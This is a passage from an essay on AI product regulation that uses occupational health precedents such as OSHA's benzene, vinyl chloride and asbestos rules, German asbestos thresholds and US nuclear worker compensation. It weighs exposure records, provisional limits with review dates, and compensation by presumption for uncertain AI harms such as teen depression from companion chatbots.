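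3. If the illness were fatal and preventing a death were worth $5 million, the ban would prevent losses of $20 billion. It would be worthwhile at a probability of 1%.

The figures are invented, and people will disagree about the $200, but the order of the answers depends on them much less than the answers themselves do. Cheap measures against serious harms need little proof, while expensive measures against mild harms may not be justified even with conclusive proof. The calculation also adds up everyone's gains and losses, which may be unfair if the harm falls on a few teenagers and the benefit on millions of adults.

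In 1980, in a case about benzene, a solvent that causes leukaemia, the US Supreme Court required OSHA to show a "significant" risk before regulating. The lead opinion suggested that a one in a thousand chance of death could well be significant and one in a billion could not. It also said OSHA did not need "anything approaching scientific certainty" to show that a risk was significant.

Britain uses a different test for compensation, a doubling of risk, which Baur reports is also the threshold for Germany's official list of occupational diseases. The 4,000 extra cases fail that test, and the added risk is too small to prove what caused any one patient's illness. But it amounts to four extra illnesses per thousand users every year, which is a lot by the court's standard and can justify regulation, even though a non-fatal illness should count for less than a death.

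### Steps between waiting and banning

Compulsory exposure records are the easiest step to justify, since they restrict nobody's use of the product. They take some storage and create a privacy risk that good security can limit, but if the suspected harm turns out to be real, researchers can study past exposure instead of starting from nothing. Tests of unaided skill before a hospital or school introduces AI are similarly easy to justify, because nobody can collect that baseline afterwards.

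The next step is a provisional limit with a fixed review date. OSHA can issue an emergency standard without the usual consultation, but must then adopt a permanent one within six months. In April 1974 it set an emergency limit for vinyl chloride of 50 parts per million, and in October it set the permanent limit at 1 part per million.

In 1983 OSHA used the same power against a slower harm, issuing an emergency standard that cut the asbestos limit from 2 fibres per cubic centimetre to 0.5. It estimated that six months at the lower limit would eventually save about 80 lives. A federal appeals court struck the standard down the following year, in part because it found the estimate too uncertain to justify skipping the usual procedure. The evidence on vinyl chloride included recent, recognisable deaths from one plant, whereas the 80 asbestos deaths were a projection. A law that allows for provisional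 limits on AI should therefore say explicitly that a statistical estimate of delayed harm can be enough to justify them.

Six months is also too short to measure a slow harm. Suppose a government limits night-time use of companion chatbots for under-18s in a randomly chosen half of its regions, and decides in advance to drop the limit if a study can rule out a 10% higher rate of depression among teenagers in the other half. If 2% become depressed each year and the study finds no difference, it needs about 850 cases in each half to exclude a 10% rise. That means following at least 42,000 teenagers in each half for a year, and more because teenagers in the same region resemble one another. The review date should come after such a study can finish, and the limit should lapse on that date unless the government renews it. If the limit continues by default, the government has little reason to pay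 for the study.

Compensation by presumption is the last step and the one that depends most on records. Under a presumption, a claimant who had the listed disease and the listed exposure does not have to prove that one caused the other. Germany recognises lung cancer in people with an asbestos dose of at least 25 fibre/ml-years, equivalent to 50 years at 0.5 fibres/ml. The man who worked in Harare from 1996 to 2008 had a dose of 1.73 fibre/ml-years, far below that threshold.

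The United States went further for workers who made its nuclear weapons. The government estimates the probability that radiation caused a worker's cancer and pays compensation if the 99th percentile of that estimate reaches 50%. A claimant whose best estimate is a risk ratio of 1.2 would qualify if the data could not exclude a ratio of 2.5, which corresponds to a probability of 60%. Uncertainty in the estimate therefore works in the worker's favour.

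No AI harm has good enough evidence for a scheme of this kind. If one ever does, the usual objection will be that most claimants would have fallen ill anyway. One answer is to pay every patient in proportion to the chance that the product caused their illness. If a case costs $10,000, the 4,000 extra cases cost $40 million, which is $1,667 for each of the 24,000 patients or a levy of $40 a year on each of the million users. But five out of six recipients would be ill for some other reason, the people the product did harm would not be fully compensated, and the company would pass the levy on. Spending the money on treatment and follow-up for everyone exposed, as the German insurers do, would avoid some of these problems.

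AI law could also copy the nuclear scheme's rule for missing records now. When records are too poor to estimate workers' doses, the government can place the whole group in a special class. Members who worked for at least 250 days and develop one of 22 listed cancers then receive compensation without a dose estimate. A similar rule for AI would presume heavy exposure whenever a company failed to keep its usage records, so deleting them would cost the company more than storing them.
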